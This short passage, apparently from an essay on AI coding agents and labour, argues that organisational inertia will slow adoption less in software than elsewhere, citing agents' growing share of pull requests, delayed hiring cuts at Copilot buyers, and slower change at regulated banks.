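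The evidence that organisations will slow the change is weaker for software than for most work. Agents' share of pull requests rose from less than one in ten to one in three within a year, and an agent that works inside a firm's existing tools needs no new building or machinery. Even so, firms that bought Copilot took most of a year to clearly reduce hiring. A regulated bank with old systems will probably move more slowly than a start-up, so its engineers have more time to adapt, though its new applicants may not.
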